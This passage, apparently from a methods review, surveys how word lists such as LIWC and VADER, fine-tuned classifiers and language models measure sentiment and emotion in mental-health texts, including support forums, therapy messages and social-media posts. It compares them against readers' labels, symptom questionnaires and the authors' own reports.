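On the NIH sentences, TextBlob, LIWC and NLPTown did slightly worse than labeling every sentence "neutral". The tools' labels also often differed. RoBERTa labeled 78% of the NIH sentences correctly and TextBlob 43%, so their labels must have differed on at least 35% of the sentences.

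LIWC was at a disadvantage because Lossio-Ventura and colleagues counted a Tone score as neutral only if it was exactly 50. Judging from its reported recall, LIWC got none of the neutral sentences right. The fairer comparison leaves those sentences out:

| Sentences that raters called positive or negative | Raters: negative | LIWC: negative | Predicted from LIWC's errors on opioid comments |
|---|---|---|---|
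| NIH | 83% | 78% | 80% |
| Stanford | 61% | 74% | 74% |

LIWC's figures here are calculated from its accuracy and recall, assuming it never labelled anything "neutral". The prediction fits the survey results well, even though the surveys used an older version of LIWC on a different kind of text. LIWC's negative share was about three-quarters in both surveys, although the true shares were 22 points apart.

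OPT's result is encouraging for researchers with little labelled data. With at most 260 sentences, it beat RoBERTa by about 10 points on the Stanford survey, although RoBERTa had trained on about 40,000 labelled tweets. On the NIH survey, it led by only 2 points.

GPT-3.5 did far better on the survey answers than the newer ChatGPT 4.0 did on the opioid comments, so the uploaded files and the unusual labelling task seem the more likely causes of that failure. The survey task was also easier. The sentences averaged 14 to 18 words, and the Stanford survey asked directly about "silver linings" and difficulties, so many answers were plainly positive or negative. Answers written to researchers would also contain few of the thanks and condolences that cause word-list errors in support forums.

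### Students' accounts of their mental health

The ranking was different when the task was to name specific emotions. *Comparative Analysis of NLP Methods for Emotion Detection in Student Responses* (Maret, Dees and Fu, 2026) used 398 short answers to the question "How is coronavirus/COVID-19 affecting your mental health?" Team members labelled each answer with any of ten categories, some of which, such as lack of routine, are circumstances more than emotions.

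The word list in this study was not a ready-made one like the NRC lexicon. A program learned it from the students' labelled answers, picking about ten words per category. MentalBERT also trained on the labelled answers, while GPT-3.5 saw no examples. These are the F1 scores for eight of the categories when the trained methods used 80% of the answers:

| Category | Learned word list | MentalBERT | GPT-3.5 |
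|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Anxiety | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Isolation | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Stress | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Lack of motivation | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| No effect or positive effects | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Negative feelings | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The word list's near-perfect score for depression depends mostly on one entry, the stem "depress". The coders must have applied the label almost only when a student used the word. GPT-3.5 may have scored lower because it also applied the label to students who described depression without naming it, though a reader might well accept those labels. The same list would be much less useful on a depression forum, where the word often just names the topic.

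The word list was nearly useless for answers from students who reported no effect or a positive one, because people can say that in many ways. MentalBERT handled these answers well but needed enough training examples. When it trained on only 20% of the data, about 80 answers, its F1 for depression fell from 0.94 to 0.11, while the word list's stayed at 0.96. With so little data, GPT-3.5 was the better choice for most categories.

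Maret and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how consistent the methods were. The index is the number of answers labeled by both methods divided by the number labeled by at least one. If two methods each flag 30 answers and 20 of those are the same, the index is 20/40, or 0.5.

Averaged over the ten categories, the highest index was 0.50, between MentalBERT and the human labels. The learned word list and GPT-3.5 each scored 0.37 against the human labels. Two other methods that classify answers by word counts agreed more with each other (0.48) than either did with the human labels. As with VADER and LIWC, similar methods can agree partly because they make similar mistakes.

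Every pair scored below 0.1 on the miscellaneous category. The coders used it for self-harm, substance abuse, trauma, eating disorders and sleep problems, so all the methods did worst on some of the disclosures that matter most in a support forum. The category was rare (about 6% of answers), and its name doesn't indicate to a model what belongs in it. Separate labels for self-harm and eating disorders would make a fairer test.

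The students were also all answering the same question, and the team removed answers that expressed none of the ten categories. Peer-support posts can be about anything, and many, such as questions about medication, would fit no category.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. In the best recent test on support-forum text, Li and colleagues also tried language models on their 400 posts from the two lung-disease communities. With the experts' codebook in the prompt, the GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models matched the majority label on 81% to 89% of posts. On the asthma posts, adding any GPT model as a sixth coder raised the panel's kappa slightly, from 0.59 to 0.60–0.61.

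Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the models' agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with one another. With only ten pairs of experts to compare, the test could have missed a modest difference. The models were weaker on neutral posts. In the second community, every GPT model had an F1 of at most 0.58 on neutral posts and at least 0.82 on negative posts.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 3 points. Li and colleagues also had some models rate their confidence. Only o3 with examples gave ratings that tracked its accuracy, so a researcher could have people check its low-confidence labels. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini gave high ratings almost every time.

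Newer models have done about as well on posts from mental-health forums, though on a narrower question. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) had two people code 100 posts from mental-health subreddits about using AI for emotional support. For the writer's sentiment towards the AI, F1 was 0.77 for GPT-5.2, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 posts, differences of that size could be due to chance. The scores also don't measure how well the models judge mood, because a despairing post that praises a chatbot counts as positive.

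Word lists do especially badly at measuring sentiment toward a specific target, such as a drug. In *Identifying Patient Sentiment in Atopic Dermatitis Treatment*, GPT-4o matched human labels on 82% of Reddit comments about eczema drugs, compared with 38% for VADER, a word list. VADER doesn't distinguish unpleasant words about the drug from unpleasant words about the eczema it treated.

Some language models have their own bias, towards negative emotions. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared four models' labels for 2,000 GoEmotions comments with the individual raters' choices. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B all chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than the raters did, and neutral 12 to 14 points less often. They also chose annoyance more often. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, chose neutral too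 often.

The models came closest to the raters on gratitude and love, which have obvious keywords, and did badly on approval and realization. A RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions matched the raters much better than any of the four, but it had probably trained on many of the 2,000 comments, which seem to come from the whole dataset. Inoshita and colleagues deliberately included many comments on which the raters disagreed, so the gaps may be smaller on ordinary Reddit comments.

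A bias like this distorts percentages even when most labels are right. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Appraise Social Media Narratives on Breast Reduction Procedures* compared how two people and two chatbots labelled 1,299 comments on videos about the surgery. The people labelled 9% and 11% of the comments negative, Claude 7% and ChatGPT 23%. A researcher using only ChatGPT would have reported at least twice as many negative comments as either person did.

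The choice of model also affects emotion counts. A model's recall divided by its precision gives the ratio of labels it assigned to labels in the human or reference set. In Gulino and Petrucci's tests on DepressionEmo, the best model, Gemma 3 27B, assigned about 5% more labels than the dataset contains. A version of Mistral adapted for psychology assigned about 60% more, and the smallest Qwen model about 60% fewer. Two teams could therefore report very different levels of hopelessness in the same forum only because they used different models.

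Using different models for posts and replies makes the two hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 78% of 400 unlabelled Reddit posts negative, while the open model GPT-OSS labelled only 32% of 15,019 comments negative. The comments may have been less negative than the posts, but the study warns against drawing that conclusion, because the two models agreed poorly on a sample of comments and no expert had labelled the comments.

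The newest models agree with each other fairly well. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 705 messages from people seeking help in emotional-support chats. Each pair of models chose the same emotion for 65% to 70% of messages (kappa 0.62 to 0.68) and agreed on whether the emotion was positive or negative for 79% to 88%. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't reveal mistakes that all three models share, such as the lean towards negative emotions that Inoshita and colleagues found in earlier models.

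## Thirteen sentiment measures and clients' symptoms in messaging therapy

Human labels show whether a tool judges a text as readers do, while symptom questionnaires can test its criterion validity, meaning whether people who report more depression or anxiety also get more negative scores for what they write. In *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes*, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) ran this second test by applying 13 sentiment measures to the messages of 6,229 clients of Talkspace, a platform where people text with licensed therapists.

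### Nine weeks of messages

The clients wrote about 760,000 messages averaging 81 words, longer than a tweet but shorter than most opening posts on a support forum. Nearly all of them filled in the PHQ-8 and the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale, three or four times over about nine weeks. Vartiainen and colleagues added the two scores to measure internalizing symptoms (depression and anxiety together) on a scale from 0 to 45. The average combined score fell from 22.2 to 15.2 during therapy.

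The researchers averaged the sentiment of each client's messages over periods of about three weeks, with about 35 messages per period, and compared each average with the questionnaire at the end of the period. They first explored the data on 3,729 clients, then checked the results on the other 2,500.

Eight of the measures, including LIWC-22, VADER and the NRC lexicon, look up words. Three are older machine-learning programs, one is a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, and one is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model.

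The first version of the study did not check whether each measure could tell positive text from negative. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, a referee asked for such a check, and the team then ran all 13 measures on 68,219 film-review sentences with human labels. The average F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.93. DistilBERT scored highest, but it had been trained on some of the same sentences. Film reviews are also a poor stand-in for therapy messages, and a few hundred hand-labelled messages from Talkspace would have been a better test.

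The measures gave very different pictures of how positive the clients sounded. These are averages for the 2,500 clients in the second group:

| Measure | F1 on film reviews | Clients | Therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (-1 to +1) | 0.93 | -0.18 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| VADER (-1 to +1) | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

DistilBERT rated the average client's messages as slightly negative, while VADER rated them as clearly positive. All three measures rated therapists' messages as more positive than clients', but a researcher couldn't use them to tell whether clients' messages were positive or negative overall.

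### Differences between clients and changes within one client

Clients with more symptoms wrote more negatively, an effect Vartiainen and colleagues call medium-sized. Clients also wrote more negatively when their symptoms were worse than usual for them, but this effect was small. The benchmarks are 0.1 for a small effect and 0.3 for a medium one. If the effects behave roughly like correlations, language would account for about 9% of the differences in symptoms between clients and about 1% of the changes in a single client's symptoms over time.

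Measures that score individual words and keep positive and negative scores separate gave the most consistent results within a client, possibly because a single net score hides mixed messages. A client who reports both a panic attack and an enjoyable visit from a friend could get the same net score as one who reports neither, but their separate positive and negative scores would both be higher. However, consistent measures aren't necessarily accurate, and DistilBERT had some of the strongest links with symptoms within a client.

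The team also tested whether changes in language came before changes in symptoms. Their model compared each client with that client's usual level and tested whether a departure from it on one measure predicted a departure on the other measure three weeks later. More positive language than usual predicted lower symptoms later, but a change in symptoms didn't predict later language. Language may therefore be an early sign of improvement, but this doesn't show that writing more positively helps people recover. Good news at work, for example, could change the messages first and the questionnaire answers a few weeks later.

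In an earlier draft, the team treated sentiment as a cause of improvement. A referee pointed out that this was circular, because the team had also used sentiment to measure symptoms. They moved that analysis to the supplement and now describe sentiment as a marker. At the same referee's request, they analysed depression and anxiety separately and found much the same pattern for both. The scores therefore seem to reflect general distress and would be little help in telling the two conditions apart.

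### Do the 13 measures agree?

Most of the measures gave results in the same direction, but they may not have measured the same thing. The correlations below are for clients' messages, shown as a range where the two groups of clients differed.

| Pair of measures | Between clients | Within a client |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC and Bing Liu's word list | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
| DistilBERT and Llama | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
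| VADER and the NRC lexicon | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.35 |
| VADER and LIWC | 0.36 to 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.30 |

VADER and LIWC share only about 13% of their variation between clients, even though each client's average covers about 120 messages. If they disagreed mostly because of random errors on single messages, averaging would have removed most of the disagreement. The two tools must differ in a more consistent way, perhaps in how they treat long messages or particular words. Both can still track symptoms, because two measures that each correlate with symptoms at 0.3 and have nothing else in common would correlate with each other at only 0.09.

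The team measured the gap between the sentiment of a client's message and that of the therapist's reply. In the first group of clients, 12 of the 13 measures showed a wider gap for people with more symptoms. But when the same client's symptoms were worse, seven measures showed a narrower gap, two showed a wider one and four showed no clear change, so a researcher using only one tool could have reported any of these three results.

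A referee also objected that subtracting one three-week average from another loses the back-and-forth of a conversation. The team replied that they had subtracted turn by turn and only then averaged. But the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so for the same set of turns the two methods give the same number. Two invented therapists show what goes missing:

| | Client's messages | Therapist's replies | Gaps | Average gap |
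|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist who follows the client's mood | -0.6, 0.2 | -0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Therapist out of step | -0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, -0.2 | 1.2, -0.4 | 0.4 |

Comparing the average tone of posts and replies on a support forum has the same weakness. Averaging the absolute gaps would distinguish the two therapists (0.4 versus 0.8).

### Recorded therapy sessions

Two studies of spoken therapy found links of about the same size. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, transcribed 751 video sessions between 94 clients and 11 therapists, most of them trainees. A BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews rated each utterance from -2 to +2, and the team averaged the ratings over the client's speaking time. Clients filled in the OQ-45, a 45-question measure of distress, before each session.

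The client's sentiment correlated with the total OQ-45 score at -0.31 and with its symptom questions at -0.34. The correlations with relationships (-0.20) and with work and social roles (-0.19) were weaker. These figures pool sessions from the same people, so they don't distinguish distressed clients who always talk negatively from clients who talk more negatively in bad weeks. Faust and colleagues got a similar result (-0.32) for clients with five or fewer sessions, but that analysis has the same limitation.

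They also checked whether the score only reflected the topic. If it did, therapists discussing the same painful subjects should sound more negative too. The therapists' sentiment did rise and fall with the clients' (0.50), but it was almost unrelated to the clients' distress (-0.02). This is useful evidence that the score reflects more than topic, though therapists usually answer bad news warmly, which could hide an effect of topic. In the Talkspace messages, therapists did sound more negative when their clients had more symptoms.

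Eberhardt, Schaffrath and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding emotions*, had a better standard for emotion itself. In 85 German sessions with 35 patients, both the patient and the therapist rated the patient's emotions after the session. A transformer fine-tuned on tweets scored every sentence the patient spoke, and the team averaged its positive and negative probabilities. These are the correlations within a patient:

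| | Classifier and patient | Classifier and therapist | Therapist and patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Negative emotion | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The classifier matched the patient's own report of positive emotion about as well as the therapist did, but the therapist did better on negative emotion. The figures are rough because there were so few sessions, and the classifier's figure for positive emotion could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.11 to 0.59.

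The classifier barely measured positive and negative emotion separately. Its positive score was related at least as closely to negative emotion (-0.39) as to positive emotion (0.35). Its positive and negative scores also moved in opposite directions (-0.77), partly because each sentence's positive, neutral and negative probabilities must add to 1. Word lists don't have this constraint, since a message can contain many positive words and many negative ones.

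The evidence on symptoms was weaker. Patients who spoke more negatively overall had more symptoms, but changes in a patient's sentiment from session to session were not significantly linked to symptoms once the models allowed for repeated sessions. Rising positive sentiment during treatment predicted less anxiety afterwards, but each patient had only two or three transcribed sessions, which is very few for measuring a trend. Eberhardt and colleagues also counted most hypotheses as supported if either the positive or the negative score gave the expected result, so each of these had two chances of being supported.

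### What averaging removes

All three studies average many messages or sentences before comparing anything, and this is the best argument for word lists because averaging reduces random error. Suppose a tool scores some posts too high and others too low, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of posts, so averaging 100 posts reduces it to 0.5 / √100 = 0.05. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that affects every post, such as scoring polite phrases as happiness.

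| Posts averaged | Random error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

After 25 posts, nearly all the remaining error is bias, so collecting more data hardly helps. A constant bias cancels out in comparisons, as with LIWC's false positives in the cancer support group, but a bias that changes, for example because a forum starts a weekly gratitude thread, looks like a change in mood.

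Averaging also removes less error when the tool makes similar mistakes across posts, as it tends to with posts by one person or on one topic. For example, someone who always writes "lol" when miserable will look cheerful however many of their posts are averaged. If the errors of any two posts correlate at 0.1, the error of an average over 100 posts is 0.17 instead of 0.05, and adding more posts cannot bring it below 0.16.

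### Tests of averaged word lists

Teodorescu and Mohammad (2023), in *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages*, tested the averaging argument on human-labelled tweets, text messages, blog posts and film-review sentences. They grouped the texts and compared each group's average score from an NRC word list with the average of its human labels. The word list did badly on single texts, but many of the correlations passed 0.9 with groups of 50, and they were in the high 0.90s with groups of 100 or more. In large groups, a simulated classifier that was right only 60% of the time on a seven-label task came close to a perfect correlation.

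Word lists did less well on specific emotions. *Frustratingly Easy Sentiment Analysis of Text Streams*, an earlier version of Teodorescu and Mohammad's paper (2022), reported correlations in the mid-0.20s for anger, fear, joy and sadness in single English texts. For groups of 200 or 300 texts, the correlations ranged from the mid-0.80s to the high 0.90s across the three languages studied.

These results are less reassuring for a forum than they look. In the main test, Teodorescu and Mohammad sorted the texts from most negative to most positive before grouping them, which made the groups differ from one another about as much as possible. With random grouping, the expected correlation between the averages would have been the same as for single texts, however large the groups, because averaging shrinks the real differences along with the errors. The 2022 paper reports the same correlations with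 texts ordered by time and in other ways, which is hard to explain unless texts of similar sentiment still fell close together.

The simulated classifier also made its mistakes at random, which real tools don't. Rescaling both sets of averages to the same mean and spread removed any constant bias from the comparison.

On a real forum, the monthly averages usually differ little. If the true monthly averages have a standard deviation of d, the tool's score for each post has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are n posts a month, the correlation between the tool's monthly averages and the true ones is d / √(d² + 0.25/n).

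| True variation between months | 100 posts a month | 10,000 posts a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.97 |

A hundred posts are more than enough to detect a large change in mood but far too few to detect a small one, such as the drop of about 0.02 that Fan and colleagues found on Twitter.

Researchers can also misapply a finding about groups of texts to groups of words. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024), a study of language and mental health, cites the finding for groups of 100 or more texts but describes scoring windows of, for example, 100 words, which would be a single support post or a handful of tweets. The study also recommends adapting the word list to the subject before scoring, which can reduce the shared bias that remains after averaging.

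### Emotion and mood in bipolar support forums

Jagfeld, Lobban and colleagues (2023), in *Posting patterns in peer online support forums*, collected 21.4 million Reddit posts by 19,685 people who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. They treated the LIWC score of a single post as a measure of the writer's emotion, which is brief, and the average score over many posts as a measure of the writer's mood, which lasts longer.

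An average over many posts is much easier to defend than a single post's score. Anxiety words made up 0.67% of the text in mental-health subreddits. At that rate, about 85% of 25-word posts, the shortest the study accepted, would contain no anxiety word. The main results are based on averages, and the 9,821 people in the first comparison had written about 660 eligible posts each.

| Share of words (LIWC) | Mental-health subreddits | Other subreddits | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
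|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 3.48% | 3.64% | -0.20 |
| Anxiety | 0.67% | 0.37% | 0.97 |
| Sadness | 0.81% | 0.45% | 1.11 |
| Anger | 0.75% | 0.78% | -0.07 |
| "I", "me", "my" | 8.82% | 6.39% | 1.63 |

Each person serves as their own control here, so differences between people can't explain the gaps. But the gaps could come from the topic of the posts, because words like "anxiety" often name a condition in these subreddits, and averaging more posts wouldn't remove that effect. Jagfeld and colleagues avoided this problem in their next comparison by measuring mood only from posts in other subreddits. People who used more anxiety and sadness words there were more likely to also post in mental-health subreddits. People who used more positive words were also more likely to do so, but that link was much weaker.

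They suggest that support forums may attract people with more extreme moods. A single positive-minus-negative score could have missed this, because someone who swings between elation and despair may average out to a neutral score. Separate averages for positive and negative emotion still can't show the swings, since someone who is mildly sad every week can have the same yearly sadness score as someone who is desperate every few months.

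Jagfeld and colleagues give four reasons for choosing LIWC over a machine-learning classifier:

- **Evidence.** Earlier research supports LIWC's emotion scores, while classifiers need labelled text similar to the posts, and GoEmotions isn't specific to people with mental-health problems.
- **Familiarity.** Clinicians know the research on therapeutic writing that LIWC came from.
- **Transparency.** Anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it.
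- **Comparison.** Most earlier language studies of bipolar disorder also used LIWC.

Familiarity and comparability make a study easier to read and place, but they don't make it more accurate, and studies that share a tool also share its errors. Transparency is an advantage if someone reads the posts behind the most frequent words. The most important reason is the evidence, which includes the 2007 experiment on memories of sad and amusing events and studies in which scores followed daily and seasonal changes in mood. Those are comparisons of averages, often between very different conditions, so they support the study's use of averages more than its treatment of a single post as an emotion. The lack of suitable training data also matters less now, because researchers can prompt a language model without any.

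Jagfeld and colleagues say their findings apply to groups, not individuals. They asked people with bipolar disorder to comment on the plan and the results. One had noticed that users who posted about doing well got almost no replies, which could make a forum's average sentiment more negative than its members' actual mood.

### From therapy clients to forum members

Talkspace clients write privately to a professional who knows their history and answers them. Forum members write to strangers, often under a pseudonym, and may post mainly when things are bad. In therapy, "sounds good!" may only signal agreement to a plan, which Vartiainen and colleagues give as an example of positive wording without positive feeling. The forum equivalent is thanking people in advance for reading. The tools may misread both, but the errors may differ in size and in how they change over time.

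Few forum members write 35 messages in the three weeks before filling in a questionnaire. Among Rutter and colleagues' Reddit users, PHQ-8 and VADER scores correlated at only -0.09. The stronger correlation at Talkspace may come from the shorter gap between messages and questionnaire, the larger amount of recent text, or the fact that clients were writing about their problems. These differences don't make the therapy result wrong, but forum researchers can't assume a medium-sized link.

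A tool can also track symptoms while mislabeling many individual posts. Suppose it labels 65% of positive posts as positive, but also 45% of negative ones. If 30% of one member's posts are positive and 70% of another's are, the tool will label about 51% and 59% of their posts positive. With a thousand posts from each, it would almost always rank the two correctly, so its scores could correlate with their symptoms. Yet it would mislabel about four in ten posts, so a moderator relying on its label for a single post would do little better than chance.

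## Authors' own emotion labels against readers and language models

A symptom questionnaire covers two weeks, so it can't show whether a tool labelled a particular post correctly. The person who wrote the post can judge that better. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social-media users to label their own posts, then had outside readers and five language models label the same posts. (A different Li and colleagues tested tools on the asthma forum.) Neither the readers' nor the models' labels matched the writers' own labels well, though the models' labels came somewhat closer.

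The participants uploaded screenshots of 729 posts from the previous year and ticked every emotion each post expressed, choosing from the 27 GoEmotions labels and neutral. Six readers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also labelled the posts, using the same screenshots and definitions as the readers. The researchers combined each group's labels by majority vote.

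These were general posts from whichever platforms the participants used most, and the team didn't sample support forums. Of the posts, 56% included images, and positive emotions outnumbered negative ones.

| Compared with the authors' labels | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 categories | F1, 7 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Readers unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
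| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

For single emotions, kappa with the authors ranged from 0 to 0.45. Readers often picked a different kind of emotion from the author even with all the positive emotions except love merged into a few groups, so the disagreement isn't only between similar emotions such as joy and excitement.

The models' lead comes entirely from recall. They ticked more emotions than the readers did, and their extra ticks were right about as often as the readers' ticks. Majority voting probably explains part of the readers' low recall. If each of three readers independently has a 40% chance of ticking an emotion that the author ticked, at least two of them will do so only 35% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than the readers did, so voting lowered the models' recall less.

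Readers did only a little better when they shared the author's age group, gender and race, and telling the models about the author's background barely changed their results. On a support forum, having lived with the same illness might matter more than any of these traits, but the study didn't test that.

Readers similar to the author matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. This is encouraging for support forums, where grief and sadness are common, but the posts studied were mostly cheerful and few probably expressed grief.

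Readers and models did best on posts with explicit wording, such as "happy" or "thank you", which a word list could also find. They did badly on posts with few cues. One author introduced a pet dove with a smiley and chose the labels love, excitement and optimism, which a stranger could hardly have guessed. Many other mismatches involved Reddit comments shown without their thread, or posts that sounded emotional but that their authors had labeled neutral. Post authors labeled 6.3% of posts neutral, while the models labeled only 0.1% neutral, or about one post.

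### A larger test in 2026

Bagdon and colleagues have since collected a much larger set, with 7,200 posts by 1,101 authors. They asked each author to recall an event that caused a particular emotion and to supply a post about it that included an image. Three readers labelled each of 1,440 posts. The team also fine-tuned CLIP, a model that handles both text and images, on the authors' labels for the other 5,760. These are the F1 scores:

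| Emotion | One reader and another | Reader and author | Fine-tuned CLIP and author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sadness | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Disgust | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Surprise | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Readers agreed with one another more than with the author on every emotion, and the gap was widest for joy. Because the readers' agreement on joy was high, a research team using them would get reliable labels for it, but those labels would often differ from what the author meant to express.

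The readers' average is close to the 0.45 to 0.47 that readers scored on seven broad groups in the earlier study, but the models' lead was smaller this time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small language model, scored 0.49 without training on the posts, against 0.48 for the readers' majority vote. Neither Qwen3-VL-8B nor CLIP is among the strongest models of 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated either test with the strongest models.

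Every post in this set had an image, so the results may not carry over fully to text-only posts. But CLIP did about as well from the text alone (0.50), and pairing posts with random images made no real difference. The triggering event mattered more than the image, and readers came closer to the author's emotion when they understood that event as the author did. Opening posts on support forums often explain events at length, which should help readers, but two-line replies usually don't explain them.

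Studies of other kinds of text have found similar results. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports that outside annotators' labels for customer-service chats agreed with the participants' own at a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.21. Alpha is an agreement measure similar to kappa and uses the same scale.

### What agreement with readers can show

Most tests of these tools, such as McDonnell and colleagues' in the cancer support group, use readers' labels as the answer key. The arithmetic of correlations shows how little such a test can establish about what the author felt. Suppose that a tool's scores correlate with readers' ratings at a and that readers' ratings correlate with the author's own at b. The tool's correlation with the author must then lie within this range:

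a × b ± √((1 - a²)(1 - b²))

A tool's correlation with readers (a) might be 0.8, which would look like a good validity result, while the readers' correlation with the author (b) is 0.5. The tool's correlation with the author could then be anywhere from -0.12 to 0.92. It will be 0.40 if the tool's departures from the readers are unrelated to the author's feelings. If the tool matches the readers perfectly, a is 1 and the tool's correlation with the author equals b.

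El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) found a similar result with speech in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on outside listeners' ratings of podcast clips, then tested the models on 273 monologues by people who had rated their own feelings straight after speaking. The table shows agreement on how positive the speaker's feelings were, measured by concordance correlation. This works like an ordinary correlation but also falls when two sets of ratings differ in average or spread.

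| Model, working from transcripts | Agreement with outside raters | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| ModernBERT | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The first column covers short segments and the second whole monologues, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But the outside raters' own scores, averaged over each monologue, agreed with the speakers' at only 0.35, so the models did nearly as well as training on listeners' ratings could allow. The models' ratings of how calm or excited the speakers felt had near-zero agreement with the speakers' own.

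One result is more hopeful for support forums, where people mostly write about things that matter a great deal to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate how much each monologue mattered personally to its speaker. The model's estimates of positivity agreed with the speakers' own at 0.8 on the most significant monologues, but agreement was near zero on the least significant. However, the most significant group is only part of a set of 273, and its monologues may be more extreme, which would make them easier to tell apart. The near-zero correlation between significance and positivity (0.01) does not rule this out, because the significant monologues could include both very happy and very unhappy ones.

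Scoring against readers' labels can also penalize a better tool. If a model finds an emotion that the writer reported but readers missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. Inoshita and colleagues found that language models assigned extra disapproval and annoyance labels. Some of these might have matched the writers' own, but GoEmotions has no writers' labels to check against.

### Emotion words and people's own reports of mood

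The equivalent test for word lists compares the emotion words people use with how they say they feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their mood several times a day. According to the record deposited with the data, each study lasted 6 to 14 days, and all four ran between 2011 and 2014 in the United States and the Netherlands. The 311 participants also let the researchers see their Facebook posts, which the team scored with LIWC.

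People's moods and LIWC's counts of emotion words in their posts didn't predict each other. But human judges' ratings of the emotion in the posts consistently predicted the writers' moods, so the posts contained information about mood that LIWC missed.

Kross and colleagues also simulated much larger samples. With enough observations, the links between emotion words and mood became statistically significant, but in three of the six models they ran in the wrong direction. In forum studies, which may have a million posts, a significant difference in emotion words between two groups of members could likewise go with the opposite difference in how they feel.

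Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, ran a similar test on everyday speech. For a week, 185 students carried a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and four times a day they reported how they had felt during a particular hour. The team transcribed what the students said, scored it with LIWC 2015 and matched it to 1,579 of the mood reports. Other assistants listened to recordings from the same hours and rated the students' emotions. The figures below are standardized coefficients for changes within each student over the week and can be interpreted much like correlations.

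| Compared with the student's own report | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC words for that emotion | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Number of words spoken | 0.20 | -0.08 |
| Observers who heard the recordings | 0.37 | 0.16 |

How much the students talked indicated their mood better than how many emotion words they used. The LIWC result stayed the same under different rules for which recordings to include.

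The comparison with observers is a little unfair to LIWC, because the observers could hear tone of voice. The Facebook judges could not, so their result is stronger evidence against counting words. The speech samples were also short, at about 177 words per report, which at the rates in these transcripts would include about a third of an anxiety word. But short samples can't be the whole explanation. When the team averaged over a whole week for 248 students, with about 2,500 words each, LIWC's correlations were still only 0.02 for positive emotion and -0.03 for negative. Observers also did poorly on the weekly averages (0.13 and 0.11), so differences between students may have been hard for anyone to detect.

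The students' most common words in LIWC's categories suggest another cause. "Ok", "good" and "alright" were the most frequent positive words, and "sorry" was the most frequent word in both the negative and sadness categories. Every "sorry to hear that" in a support forum would therefore count towards the sadness score.

Other studies have found that emotion words do track people's own reports. In *The words of our inner worlds*, participants described dreams and episodes of mind-wandering and rated how positive and negative each one felt. LIWC scores correlated with the ratings, both between people and across reports by the same person. In *Sharing feelings online*, Settanni and Marengo (2015) found that among 201 Italian Facebook users, those with more depression and anxiety expressed negative emotion more often. The strength of the correlation can vary a lot between datasets. In *Language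 measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, language measures of positive or negative feeling correlated with self-reports at 0.07 to 0.20 in one dataset and 0.51 to 0.64 in another.

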